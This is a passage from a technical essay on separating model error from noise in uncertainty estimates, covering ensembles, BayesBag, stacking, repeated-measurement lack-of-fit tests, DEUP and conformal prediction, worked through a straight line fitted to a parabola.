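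But the mean of this forecast is a flat line at −1/3, with an expected squared error of 0.543, more than five times that of the best single line. This Q may not be the one that minimises the log score, but it shows that a large improvement in log score can accompany a worse mean.

The spread works well as a warning here. The aleatoric term is 0.01, which is correct, and the epistemic term averages 0.533 regardless of the number of observations. The epistemic term is largest at the ends of the range, where the mean forecast is furthest from the parabola (own calculation). The analyst would see that something is wrong with the straight-line model, but she would still have to add x² to predict the mean correctly.

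The warning is much weaker if the noise variance already includes the misfit. With the noise variance held at its fitted value of 0.0989, the best Gaussian Q has variance only in the slope, so the epistemic term is about 0.08 at x = 1 and zero at x = 0. The forecast's total variance at x = 1 is then 0.18, while the expected squared error there is 0.52 (own calculation).

### An application to physical models

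White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, applied the approach to simplified physical models. Model-form uncertainty is their term for uncertainty about the assumptions built into a model's equations. They first fitted a straight line to 40 points from the curve 2xᵖ + 1, for x between 0 and 2, with known noise. As they raised p, making the curve bend more, standard inference stayed overconfident, while the prediction-oriented intervals widened enough to include the data.

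Unlike the objective of McLatchie and colleagues, theirs treats the 40 points as a single observation and scores the joint density of those points, so each line in Q has to fit all of them at once. Without the prior penalty, the best Q for this score is a point mass at the maximum-likelihood line, however badly that line fits. For a linear model with known Gaussian noise, the spread of the best Gaussian Q depends on the prior, the inputs, the noise and the distance between the prior mean and the best line, but not on the part of the misfit that no line can remove (own calculation).

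This changes how to read their comparison for p = 2. The summed variances of the intercept and slope were 0.435 with the joint density and 1.956 when they scored each point separately and added the scores. White and colleagues regard the second method as an approximation that inflates the uncertainty by ignoring correlations, but it is the exact objective in McLatchie and colleagues' formulation. If the prior were centred on the best line, the joint version would give a summed variance of about 0.24 for any p, and this would shrink towards zero as data accumulated (own calculation). The widening in their first experiment therefore need not be a response to misfit.

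The second experiment does score the points separately. It simulated a contaminant carried by groundwater through uneven rock, with 64 noisy concentration readings. The fitted model ignored the extra dispersion that the rock causes and estimated only the water's speed and a diffusion coefficient. Standard inference concentrated on wrong values of both, and its forecast intervals missed much of the data. The prediction-oriented posterior's intervals included the data, and its parameter estimates were less biased, although some bias remained in the diffusion coefficient.

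White and colleagues then added an approximate dispersion term with two more unknowns. The intervals became narrower and still included the data. The extra term reduced the bias in the estimated diffusion coefficient but increased the bias in the estimated speed. They judged coverage from plots of a single simulated dataset and reported no coverage rates.

### The cost of fitting the average

Unlike a standard posterior, the new posterior can't serve as the prior for the next batch of data. Each observation's contribution depends on how well the whole mixture predicts it, and the mixture changes when new data arrive, so the analyst has to keep all the data and solve the problem again. The new posterior therefore doesn't meet the batching requirement from which Bissiri and colleagues derived the generalised posterior.

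The solution also has no explicit formula, even in simple models. McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with a set of particles, each a single parameter value. At every step, each particle moves in a direction that lowers the objective and receives a small random push. For the log score, an observation's pull on a particle is divided by the observation's average density under the other particles. Observations that the others already predict well have little pull, so the particles spread out to cover different parts of the data.

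They used between 16 and 256 particles and a few thousand steps in most experiments. The method converges to the exact posterior as the number of particles and the running time grow and the step size shrinks. In practice, the results depend on the step size, and too few particles can miss a peak. McLatchie and colleagues say that simple implementations are infeasible for models with many parameters.

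White and colleagues also found that the joint log score of the averaged forecast is hard to estimate. With 100 random parameter values, the error reached about 600%, compared with about 20% for the standard objective. They needed about 10,000 values for a reliable estimate. Most parameter values give the data almost no density, so the few that give it much more dominate the average. The standard objective uses logarithms, which vary much less.

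An optimiser needs a new estimate at every step. At the default of 100 model runs per step, the 10,000 steps of the groundwater example would take a million runs (own calculation). That was feasible because the groundwater equations have an explicit solution, but a million runs of a simulation that takes an hour per run would need more than a century of computing time.

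## What ensembles can and cannot reveal

Fitting a posterior to the averaged prediction is still impractical for large networks, so many practitioners train an ensemble and use the disagreement between its members as the epistemic term. Whether model error shows up in that disagreement depends on what the members have in common.

### Error that all members share

Suppose that K models predict m₁, …, m_K at some input, that the average prediction is m̄, and that the true mean there is f. Then

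(m̄ − f)² = average of (mₖ − f)² − average of (mₖ − m̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. This follows from writing each member's error as (mₖ − m̄) + (m̄ − f), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from m̄ average to zero. The disagreement is the variance of the means, which is the epistemic term in the variance formula.

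For example, the parabola's height at x = 1 is 1. If two fitted lines have heights of 0.30 and 0.36 there, their average squared error is 0.4498, their disagreement is 0.0009, and the ensemble's squared error is 0.4489 (own calculation). Averaging the lines barely reduces the error because both are far too low.

Member k's prediction is mₖ = f + b + eₖ, where f is the true value, b is the error all members share, and the eₖ average zero. The squared error of the ensemble mean is b², and the disagreement is the average of eₖ². Because b cancels out of the disagreement, the epistemic term is the same whether b is 0 or 10.

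More members don't help with b either. Let v be the expected squared error of one member, and c the expected product of two members' errors. An ensemble of K members then has an expected squared error of c + (v − c)/K and an expected disagreement of (1 − 1/K)(v − c) (own calculation). As K grows, the error falls toward c and the disagreement rises toward v − c. Disagreement therefore measures only the error that averaging removes.

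### Refitting the straight line

The members of a deep ensemble, the usual kind for neural networks, differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. If the model is a straight line fitted by least squares, the data have only one best line and training reaches it from every seed, so the disagreement between the members' predictions is zero with ten observations or ten thousand. Neural networks have many solutions with low training loss, so different seeds do produce some disagreement.

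A bootstrap ensemble also varies the data. For each member, the analyst draws n observations with replacement from the original n and refits the model. Lines fitted to the parabola this way differ less as the sample grows. The variance of their heights at x = 1 is about 0.548/n, or 0.0055 after 100 observations and 0.000055 after 10,000. The squared error there stays near 0.444 (own calculation), because every resample comes from the same parabola and every refitted line misses it in nearly the same way.

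BayesBag averages the posteriors from 50 to 100 bootstrap resamples of the data into a single "bagged" posterior. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved that when each resample is the size of the original dataset, the bagged posterior's covariance is approximately the standard posterior covariance plus the sandwich covariance. This prevents overconfidence about the KL-closest parameter, but it doubles the posterior variance when the model is correct. Both covariances still shrink like 1/n, and the bagged posterior concentrates around the same wrong line as the standard posterior. With the noise variance known to be 0.01, the variance of the line's height at x = 1 is 0.588/n (own calculation).

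The ratio of the two covariances doesn't shrink, however, and Huggins and Miller use it to detect misspecification. For large samples, their mismatch index for a parameter is

(sandwich variance − posterior variance) / (sandwich variance + posterior variance)

An index near zero gives no evidence of a mismatch, and a positive index means the standard posterior is overconfident. If the noise variance is fixed at 0.01, the index is 0.82 for the line's intercept and 0.87 for its slope, regardless of the number of observations. These values clearly signal the misfit, which the epistemic term does not. But if the analyst estimates the noise variance, the inflated estimate widens the standard posterior, and the index falls to 0 for the intercept and 0.20 for the slope. The index also can't distinguish misfit from uneven noise. If the true mean were flat and the noise variance at each x were 0.01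 plus the squared misfit between the line and the parabola there, both parameters would have the same index values (own calculation).

### Ten networks against two hundred

In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jiménez and colleagues tested deep ensembles on a problem where the true curve and noise variance are known. The curve is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), for x between 0 and 1, and the noise variance is x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve passes through about seven and a half full cycles with almost no noise (own calculation). Beyond 0.4, the curve is smooth but the noise is much larger. A good method should therefore report little noise and high epistemic uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right.

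In one experiment, ten networks were trained from different seeds on the same 50, 100 or 500 observations. Each network had four hidden layers of 100 units and predicted both a mean and a noise variance. For comparison, 20 fresh datasets were drawn from the true process, and ten networks were trained on each. The predictions of these 200 networks form the reference distribution. Its variance is the average variance between seeds within a dataset plus the variance between datasets after averaging over seeds.

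On the left, the ten networks agreed on a wrong curve and the fitted noise was too large. More observations reduced the disagreement further but did not correct the noise estimate. The reference distribution's variance also fell where its mean was wrong. This distribution includes all the variation that seeds and sampling can produce, so having only ten networks or one dataset doesn't explain the missing uncertainty.

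Jiménez and colleagues repeated the experiment with other methods. The table gives averages over the test set for 500 observations.

| Method | Epistemic term (variance) | Error of the average prediction | Error of the estimated noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.003 | 0.085 | 0.131 |
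| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.008 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| Variational inference | 0.009 | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.013 | 0.168 | 0.967 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.487 | 0.115 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.378 | 0.129 | 1.936 |

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in one network for each prediction. Deep evidential regression trains one network to output a distribution over forecasts directly. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around one trained set of weights, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws many sets of weights from the posterior.

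For the deep ensemble, an average error of 0.100 implies a mean squared error of at least 0.010, or two and a half times its epistemic term (own calculation). The two methods with very large epistemic terms are no better guides. They report about 30 times the reference variance or more, although their average predictions are off by about as much as the ensemble's. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high estimates to a failure to learn the function from so little data. (The absolute noise levels in their results are hard to interpret. The estimated standard deviations are mostly near 1, while the stated formula implies a true average of 0.58 (own calculation). They may have rescaled the data.)

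Another experiment predicted the logarithm of taxi trip duration in New York from 14 inputs. Dividing 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and training five networks on each gave a reference distribution of 500 networks. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave an average epistemic variance of 0.0083, compared with a reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from seeds and 0.0033 from the choice of data (own calculation from the reported differences). The ensemble therefore captured most of the variation between seeds but little of the variation from the choice of data.

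The taxi data give weaker evidence about inflated noise. Nobody knows the true noise in taxi trips, so Jiménez and colleagues estimated it with five networks trained on all the data. The ensemble's average noise estimate differed from that estimate by only 0.0004. The difference was larger where the predictions were less accurate, which agrees with the synthetic experiment. But if the networks trained on all the data make the same systematic errors as the ensemble, the comparison can't reveal them.

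### Seeds and resampling in classifiers

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account of deep ensembles. They prove that the ratio of a bootstrap estimate of the mutual information to the Bayesian value approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. They then split the estimate into a part due to resampling and a part due to random seeds, and show that a deep ensemble measures approximately the part due to seeds.

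To compare the parts, they trained one ensemble on the full data and others on reweighted versions of it, which took 110 networks for the CIFAR-10 images (own calculation). The resampling part averaged 0.21 times the seed part for CIFAR-10, 0.42 for news articles, 0.50 for the large image collection ImageNet and 0.55 for photographs of skin lesions. Deep ensembles gave estimates 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part, and largely agreed with it about which inputs were most uncertain. A similar ratio for the taxi experiment is 0.34, although it uses variance instead of mutual information (own calculation).

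Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture the larger part. They suggest that a practitioner who wants less uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. This is reasonable advice for reducing variation between seeds. But all members of a deep ensemble train on the same sample, so the error due to that sample is part of the shared error c, which a bigger ensemble leaves unchanged.

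Their proof assumes that the model contains the truth, which they acknowledge is doubtful for neural networks. For the straight line with known noise, the bootstrap variance at x = 1 is about 14 times the posterior variance, so their ratio does not approach 1, although both variances go to zero (own calculation). The theorem and the experiments therefore support deep ensembles as a measure of variation between fits, but they do not test whether the fits share an error.

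### Why flexible networks still share an error

A network large enough to represent the oscillating curve can still fail to learn it, because training on a finite dataset requires some form of regularisation, such as penalising large weights or stopping early. Regularisation makes the fitted function less sensitive to the particular sample, which reduces the variance between fits but biases them all in the same direction.

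The earlier model y = cx² shows both effects. Adding a penalty of 0.05c² to the average squared error shrinks the fitted c from 1 to 0.8 on average. With the inputs held fixed, the variance of c over repeated measurements falls from 0.05/n to 0.032/n, which reduces the epistemic term by 36%. After 100 observations, the refitted curves have a standard deviation of only 0.018 at x = 1, but they are too low there by 0.2 on average, eleven times that standard deviation (own calculation).

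More data don't remove this error if the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the average loss. The influence of a fixed Bayesian prior, by contrast, fades as observations accumulate. The analyst can also weaken the penalty as the sample grows, but she has to decide to do so, and the low disagreement among ensemble members gives her no reason to.

### Disagreement in larger networks

Several researchers have found that disagreement also falls as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, begins with a case where the cause is clear. If we average the predictions within each of ten groups of networks, we can treat the ten averages as the members of a new ensemble. As the groups grow, every average approaches the same value, so the disagreement between the averages goes to zero, even though the networks within each group still disagree as much as before.

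Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups. Using fewer, larger groups lowered the mutual information on pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, and made it somewhat worse at distinguishing those pictures from CIFAR-10 pictures. In a small regression problem with only four training points, the disagreement vanished even far from the data.

Kirsch next trained ensembles of ten single networks to recognise handwritten digits, increasing the width of the networks, and reproduced a finding by Fellaji and Pennerath. Wider networks were about as accurate as narrow ones but disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. Despite disagreeing less, the ensembles of wider networks were slightly better at detecting that the clothing pictures were unfamiliar. Fellaji and Pennerath, however, found that detection became markedly worse with width for networks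 trained on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network may already average over many smaller networks inside it, so an ensemble of wide networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. He says that other explanations could fit the results. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar collapse in ensembles of networks designed for data with nodes and links. The independently trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

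Falling disagreement may only mean that training has become more stable, so it isn't bad in itself. But it changes what the epistemic term means, as the identity for squared error shows. If the average member's error stays the same while disagreement goes to zero, the ensemble's error rises to that of a single member, and all the members make the same error. The epistemic term is then zero, so it measures none of the remaining error.

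### Training members to disagree

One remedy is to reward ensemble members for differing. Masegosa's variance term does this during training. Kirsch instead extracted ten smaller networks from one wide digit classifier, choosing subsets of its weights that differed as much as possible while keeping the training loss low. The extracted ensemble had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained wide networks, but the ensemble's total uncertainty was less useful for detecting unfamiliar pictures than the original network's.

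Kirsch used the separate predictions that large pretrained image models make for different parts of a picture before averaging them, which required no further training. For one family of models, rejecting the pictures with the highest mutual information improved accuracy and log scores on the rest but worsened calibration. Kirsch calls the overall results "mixed but promising".

Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing can reveal where the data don't determine the prediction. In the earlier model y = bx + c|x| with observations only at positive x, members could fit the data equally well and still make very different predictions at negative x. This method works poorly when the model is wrong but the data still rule out disagreement. For straight lines, a member's expected squared error exceeds that of the best line by exactly its mean squared distance from that line. If the analyst accepts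 lines with an excess error of up to 0.01, their average disagreement can't exceed 0.01. For the disagreement to match the best line's misfit to the parabola, 0.0889, she would have to accept lines with an expected squared error of up to 0.188, compared with 0.099 for the best line (own calculation). The size of the epistemic term would then depend on how poor a fit she accepts, not on the best line's error.

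### Combining different kinds of model

Ensemble members from different model classes can be wrong in different ways. Suppose the analyst fits both a line and a quadratic to the parabola and gives them equal weight. With plenty of data, the line predicts 1/3 at x = 1 and the quadratic predicts the true value, 1, so the variance of the means is (2/3)²/4, or 0.11. The averaged prediction is 2/3, and its squared error is also 0.11 (own calculation). The variance between members now equals the squared error at this point, and it won't shrink as data accumulate.

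This works because one member of the ensemble is right. An analyst who knew that would use only the quadratic, and Bayesian model averaging leads her to the same choice. It treats the class as another unknown and weights each class by its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability density the class gives to all the data after averaging over its parameters. If both classes estimate the noise variance, the line's log marginal likelihood falls behind the quadratic's by about 1.15 nats per observation. After 20 observations, the odds against the line are on the order of a billion to one (own calculation). The epistemic term falls towards zero, as it should, because the quadratic class contains the truth.

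The same thing happens when no class contains the truth. For large n, the log marginal likelihood of a class is approximately

−n × (expected log score of its best distribution) − (d/2) log n

where d is its number of parameters. The first term grows faster than the second, so any fixed difference in expected log score eventually decides the outcome. Suppose the true curve is x⁴ instead of x². The best quadratic has a mean squared misfit of 0.0058, against 0.071 for the best line, and it gains 0.82 nats per observation. Averaging therefore discards the line just as firmly. The quadratic predicts 0.77 at x = 1, where the true mean is 1, but no disagreement remains to signal this (own calculation).

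When two wrong model classes fit almost equally well, the choice between them can be arbitrary, as with the 0.9 and 0.1 coin models when the coin is fair. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) applies BayesBag to this problem, averaging each model's posterior probability over resampled datasets. If the resamples are as large as the original dataset, the averaged probability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas the ordinary posterior probability is almost exactly 0 or 1. If the resample size grows more slowly than the dataset size n but faster than √n, the averaged probability converges to 1/2, and the combined forecast for the fair coin is correctly 50% heads.

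BayesBag still selects a model when one is clearly better. After 60 heads and 40 tails, it gives the 0.1 model a weight of about 2%, compared with one in 10¹⁹ under standard Bayes. If heads keep coming up 60% of the time, the BayesBag weight also goes to zero (own calculation).

### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined forecast predicts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend it for what statisticians call the M-open setting, where the true distribution isn't among the candidates and nobody can write it down. For each observation, every model makes a forecast from all the other observations. The weights w₁, …, w_K, which can't be negative and must add up to one, then maximise

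(1/n) Σ log [w₁ p₁(yᵢ) + … + w_K p_K(yᵢ)]

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the density that model k gave to the omitted outcome. Like the posterior objectives that score the averaged forecast, this one takes the logarithm after averaging, but it chooses weights for a few fitted models instead of a distribution over all parameter values. For the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, stacking gives the 0.9 model 62.5% of the weight in the limit, and so finds the correct forecast.

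Omitting each observation when predicting it keeps a model from gaining weight by memorising it. Doing this exactly would require refitting each model n times, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once and reweight its posterior draws to approximate the omissions. Stacking also depends less on vague priors than weighting by marginal likelihood does. If the data already determine a parameter well, making its prior ten times as wide barely changes the forecasts but divides the model's marginal likelihood by about ten.

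*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives conditions under which leave-one-out weighting is asymptotically the best Bayesian decision. This justification is less secure in the strict M-open case, where no true distribution is specified for defining convergence. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for a method in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models. There is no reason to expect any of those candidates to be true, so likelihood-based weights can concentrate on a single wrong one.

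Stacking can also improve the predicted mean when each class captures a different part of it. Suppose the true mean is 1.1x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. One class uses only x₁ and the other only x₂. With a noise variance of 0.01, the first class scores 0.093 nats per observation better than the second, so Bayesian averaging gives it practically all the weight after 1,000 observations. The mean squared distance between the first class's predictions and the true mean is 0.333. An older form of stacking, which minimises squared error, gives the classes weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and reduces this distance to 0.18. The disagreement between the two classes is also 0.18 and persists as data accumulate (own calculation).

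The disagreement equals the error in this example because the two classes make uncorrelated errors. Yao and colleagues would ideally build a larger model that includes both classes, and here a regression on x₁ and x₂ together would remove the error. Suppose the true mean also includes x₃², where x₃ is a third independent input with the same range, and neither class can represent this term. The stacking weights and the disagreement don't change, but the squared error of the combined prediction rises from 0.18 to 0.27 (own calculation).

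## How to tell model error from noise with outside evidence

The fitted noise mixes real randomness with the error that the forecasts share, and disagreement between the forecasts doesn't measure that shared error. To separate the error from the randomness, an analyst needs a particular kind of extra data or an assumption about the true curve.

### One observation per input

Suppose she has 20 observations of the parabola, no two at the same x. A jagged curve through all 20 points explains them with no noise at all. A flat line also explains them if the noise at each x is as large as the residual there. The true explanation, a parabola with a noise variance of 0.01, lies between these extremes.

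Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found both extremes in networks that predict a mean and a noise level for each input. If the mean passes exactly through one training point, the log score can improve without limit as the predicted noise there shrinks, so training needs a penalty on complexity. They penalised both the mean function and the noise function, and varied the balance between the two penalties. When they put nearly all of the penalty on the mean, the networks predicted a flat line and a noise level that matched each residual. When they put nearly all of it on the noise function, the mean passed through the data and the predicted noise vanished. When the total penalty was weak, a small change in the balance switched the networks abruptly from one extreme to the other.

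The same data can therefore yield an aleatoric term anywhere from zero to the full residual variance, depending on how the analyst sets the penalties. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) still lists variance overfitting among the main problems of heteroskedastic networks.

Held-out data help her choose the penalties, because a curve that fits the noise predicts new outcomes badly. But she can't use them to prove that the remaining error is noise, since the true curve might jump up and down between the observed inputs. Lee and Barber (2021) study this limit in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, for outcomes between 0 and 1. They consider intervals that contain the true mean at a new input with 95% probability, whatever the distribution of the data. If x is continuous, any such interval must also contain the new outcome with at least 95% probability, so it can't shrink to a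 point as data accumulate, however smooth the true curve is. With roughly Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the interval's average width can't fall below about 0.39 (own calculation).

### Repeated measurements

Two measurements at the same x share the true mean, so their difference contains only noise. Half the mean squared difference of such pairs estimates the noise variance without a fitted model. In the parabola example, this estimate averages 0.01, while the residual variance of the best line is 0.0989, so the remaining 0.0889 is model error. With 50 pairs, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.002 (own calculation, for Gaussian noise), precise enough to rule out 0.0989 as the noise variance.

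Pairs of measurements at the same input also show where the model is wrong. For each repeated input, Lee and Barber take the squared distance between the average outcome and the prediction, then subtract the amount expected from noise in the average. For a pair, this equals the product of the two residuals (own calculation). Suppose two measurements at x = 1 are 1.08 and 0.95. The line predicts 0.333, so the residuals are 0.747 and 0.617 and their product is 0.46, close to the true squared misfit of 0.444. If the line were right, independent noise would make the product positive as often as negative.

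The classical lack-of-fit test turns this comparison into a significance test. Take n observations at k distinct inputs and a linear model with d parameters, and compute

F = [Σ nᵢ (ȳᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (k − d)] / [Σ Σ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (n − k)]

Here yᵢⱼ is measurement j at input i, nᵢ is the number of measurements there, ȳᵢ is their average and ŷᵢ is the prediction. The denominator estimates the noise variance from the repeated measurements alone. The numerator estimates the same variance if the model's mean is right, and a larger value if the mean is wrong. If the mean is right and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, F follows a known distribution centred near 1.

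With two measurements at each of ten evenly spaced inputs from −0.9 to 0.9, the numerator averages 0.221 and the denominator 0.01. Their ratio is about 22, well above the 5% threshold of 3.07 (own calculation). Twenty observations are therefore enough to detect an error that the epistemic term would not reflect even after 10,000.

Everything that isn't among the inputs must vary between repeats as it varies between ordinary observations. In the flipping-slope example, y equals zx plus noise, and the analyst doesn't record z. If z changes independently between the two measurements of a pair, the pairs correctly give an average noise variance of 0.343. If both measurements come from the same machine on the same day and share one z, the pairs give only 0.01. The test then counts the other 0.333 as error in the line, although no function of x could remove it (own calculation).

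Inputs sometimes repeat by chance. If x takes a million equally likely values, 10,000 observations contain about 50 pairs with the same x (own calculation). Lee and Barber prove that intervals for the true mean can shrink if the number of likely input values is small compared with n², where n is the number of observations, even if it is larger than n. They centre their interval on whatever function the analyst has fitted and widen it according to the error estimated from repeats, so the guarantee holds even for a bad model.

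Without exact repeats, she can compare neighbours. With 1,000 observations of the parabola, estimating the noise variance from differences between adjacent points overstates it by only about 0.000005 (own calculation). This method assumes that the true curve is smooth at the scale of the gaps, which she can't confirm from the data. It also works poorly with many inputs, because even the nearest neighbours are far apart. For curves with a known limit on their steepness, Lee and Barber cite a rate that gives interval widths proportional to n^(−1/3) with one input, where n is the number of observations. With 20 inputs the exponent is −1/22, so going from 100 to 10,000 observations narrows the interval by less than a fifth (own calculation).

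### Predicting the held-out loss

Another approach trains a second model to predict how wrong the first one will be. In *DEUP* (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) define epistemic uncertainty at x as the excess risk, which is the predictor's expected loss there minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve. This is the squared distance from the true mean for squared error and the KL divergence for the log score, so it includes all of the model error.

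For a fixed dataset, the algorithm has four steps:

- train the main predictor;
- compute its loss on each observation in a held-out set;
- train a second model, e(x), to predict those losses from the inputs;
- subtract an estimate of the noise, a(x), and report e(x) − a(x).

The table applies this to the flat line fitted to the parabola, with plenty of held-out data (own calculation). The third column uses the correct noise variance, which repeated measurements would give, and the fourth uses the line's fitted variance.

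| Input | Predicted loss e(x) | Minus 0.01 | Minus 0.0989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.022 |
| x = 0.577 | 0.010 | 0 | −0.089 |
| x = 1 | 0.454 | 0.444 | 0.356 |
| Average | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0 |

The third column equals the squared misfit. The fourth column averages zero because the fitted variance already contains the misfit. If the analyst instead takes a(x) from a model whose noise variance can vary freely with x around the same line, the result is zero everywhere. The second model finds where the errors are large, but separating misfit from noise depends entirely on a(x).

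Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating a(x) from repeated outcomes, or setting it to zero when the process is known to have no noise. If neither is possible, they use the predicted loss as a pessimistic estimate of model error. This ranks inputs adequately if the noise is about the same everywhere, but if the noise is uneven, an active-learning program would choose the noisiest inputs.

When a program chooses its own data, the main predictor's errors change after every new observation. Lahlou and colleagues therefore test the predictor on each new point before adding the point to the training set. They also give the second model features that describe the current data, such as the density of training points near x and the variance of a Gaussian process at x.

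In one of their tests, a network had to predict the joint effect of each of 1,385 pairs of cancer drugs. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.47 for their method, 0.30 for a deep ensemble and 0.14 for Monte Carlo dropout. Their method's 68% intervals contained 36% of outcomes, compared with 11% for each of the other two. This is a clear improvement, but the intervals are still much too narrow.

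In another test, networks trained on CIFAR-10 images also received pictures of house numbers. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble. The two methods detected unfamiliar pictures equally well.

These experiments support the claim that held-out errors predict future errors better than disagreement does. They provide little evidence about separating error from noise, because neither one subtracted a noise estimate. Lahlou and colleagues demonstrated the subtraction only on a simulated curve, where each training input had a second outcome and a linear regression estimated the noise from the pairs. Some of the resulting uncertainties were negative, and they recommend clipping these in practice.

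### A term for the discrepancy

Instead of measuring the misfit after fitting, the analyst can include it in the model. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed this for computer simulations in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). For the straight line, their approach amounts to

y = a + bx + δ(x) + noise

The discrepancy δ is an unknown function with a Gaussian process prior, which typically favours smooth functions. With enough data, a + bx + δ(x) approaches the parabola and the fitted noise variance approaches 0.01. The epistemic term still goes to zero within the range of the data, but this is now appropriate because the forecast is correct there. Smoothness again separates δ from noise. If the prior lets δ vary over distances as short as the gap between neighbouring observations, δ can fit the noise as well.

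The new term makes a and b hard to estimate. Suppose that inputs run from 0 to 1 and that b is a physical quantity, the rate at which y rises at x = 0, with a true value of zero. The data fit equally well with b = 0 and δ(x) = x² or with b = 1 and δ(x) = x² − x, since the sum is x² either way. A prior that gives more weight to small discrepancies favours a value of b near 1, the slope of the best-fitting line over this range (own calculation).

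Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan examined this confounding in *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014). They found that recovering the true parameter requires both a discrepancy term and realistic prior information about the discrepancy. In the example here, it would be enough to know that the line is accurate near x = 0, so that δ and its slope are both zero there, which leaves a = 0 and b = 0 as the only solution (own calculation). That knowledge has to come from the science behind the model.

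The same difficulty affects predictions outside the data. At x = 2, the observations barely constrain δ, so the forecast depends mostly on the prior on δ. White and colleagues instead add their correction to the governing equations as a physical term with unknown parameters. This limits the correction to forms that make physical sense, although they expect such terms to reduce misspecification but rarely eliminate it.

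### Predictive checks and residuals by region

A posterior predictive check needs no new data. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a new dataset from each, and uses some statistic to compare the real data with the simulated ones. The statistic she chooses determines what the check can find. If she estimated the noise variance, the overall spread of the residuals will match the simulations however badly the line fits, because she fitted the variance to that spread.

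The average residual in one part of the input range is more revealing. Of 100 observations of the parabola, about 20 have x beyond ±0.8, and their residuals from the flat line average 0.48. If the fitted model were correct, this average would be near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the observed value is almost seven standard deviations away (own calculation).

Averaging the residuals by region also distinguishes a curved mean from noise that is larger at the ends, which the mismatch index of Huggins and Miller could not do. If the true mean were flat and only the noise were larger at the ends, the residuals there would be large but would average about zero. Misfit keeps the same sign across a region, so the average is not zero, as long as the region is small enough that the curve doesn't cross the line repeatedly.

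White and colleagues name poor coverage and asymmetric residuals as signs of misspecification, but asymmetry is less dependable. If the true curve is x³ and x runs from −1 to 1, the residuals from the best line are symmetric overall, but their averages within regions of x still show the misfit (own calculation). With many inputs there are many possible regions, and some will look bad by chance, so a pattern found in one half of the data needs to be confirmed in the other half.

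### What conformal intervals guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from held-out errors. In its simplest version, the analyst fits the line on part of the data, computes the absolute errors on 99 other observations, and uses the 95th smallest error as the half-width for every future interval. Suppose the 99 observations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with 95% probability. This holds even if the line is wrong. Lee and Barber contrast these intervals for outcomes with intervals for the true mean, since anyone can check the coverage of outcomes on held-out data.

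The conformal guarantee applies to coverage averaged over inputs. For the flat line and a large held-out set, the conformal interval has a half-width of about 0.58 and covers 99% at x = 0 but 21% at x = 1 (own calculation). The Gaussian interval from the fitted noise variance covered 31% at x = 1, so the conformal interval is worse there, although its average coverage is closer to 95%. If the analyst divides each held-out error by the square root of the predicted loss e(x) before ranking the errors, the intervals widen where the line fits badly, and coverage stays between about 89% and 100% at every x (own calculation).

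Neither version separates model error from noise. If the true mean were flat and the noise, independent of x, had the same overall distribution as the line's errors, the predicted mean would be right everywhere, but the constant-width interval would be exactly the same (own calculation).

The guarantee also fails to hold when future inputs come from a different distribution. If they all lie between 0.8 and 1, the constant-width interval covers about 76% of outcomes (own calculation). A program that chooses its own training inputs creates this kind of mismatch by design.

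### Data collection under the wrong model

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, tested what happens when a program that chooses its own observations has the wrong model. The data came from the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus noise, but the program fitted a straight line to ten observations that it chose one at a time. The test inputs ran from −4 to 4. Over 20 runs, choosing inputs by mutual information led to larger errors than choosing them at random. When the model included x², the methods had similar errors.

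For a line with known noise, mutual information is again highest at the ends of the range. If every observation is at −4 or 4, the fitted line approaches 2x − 7. The mean squared distance of that line from the true curve is 34, compared with 5.7 for the best line (own calculation).

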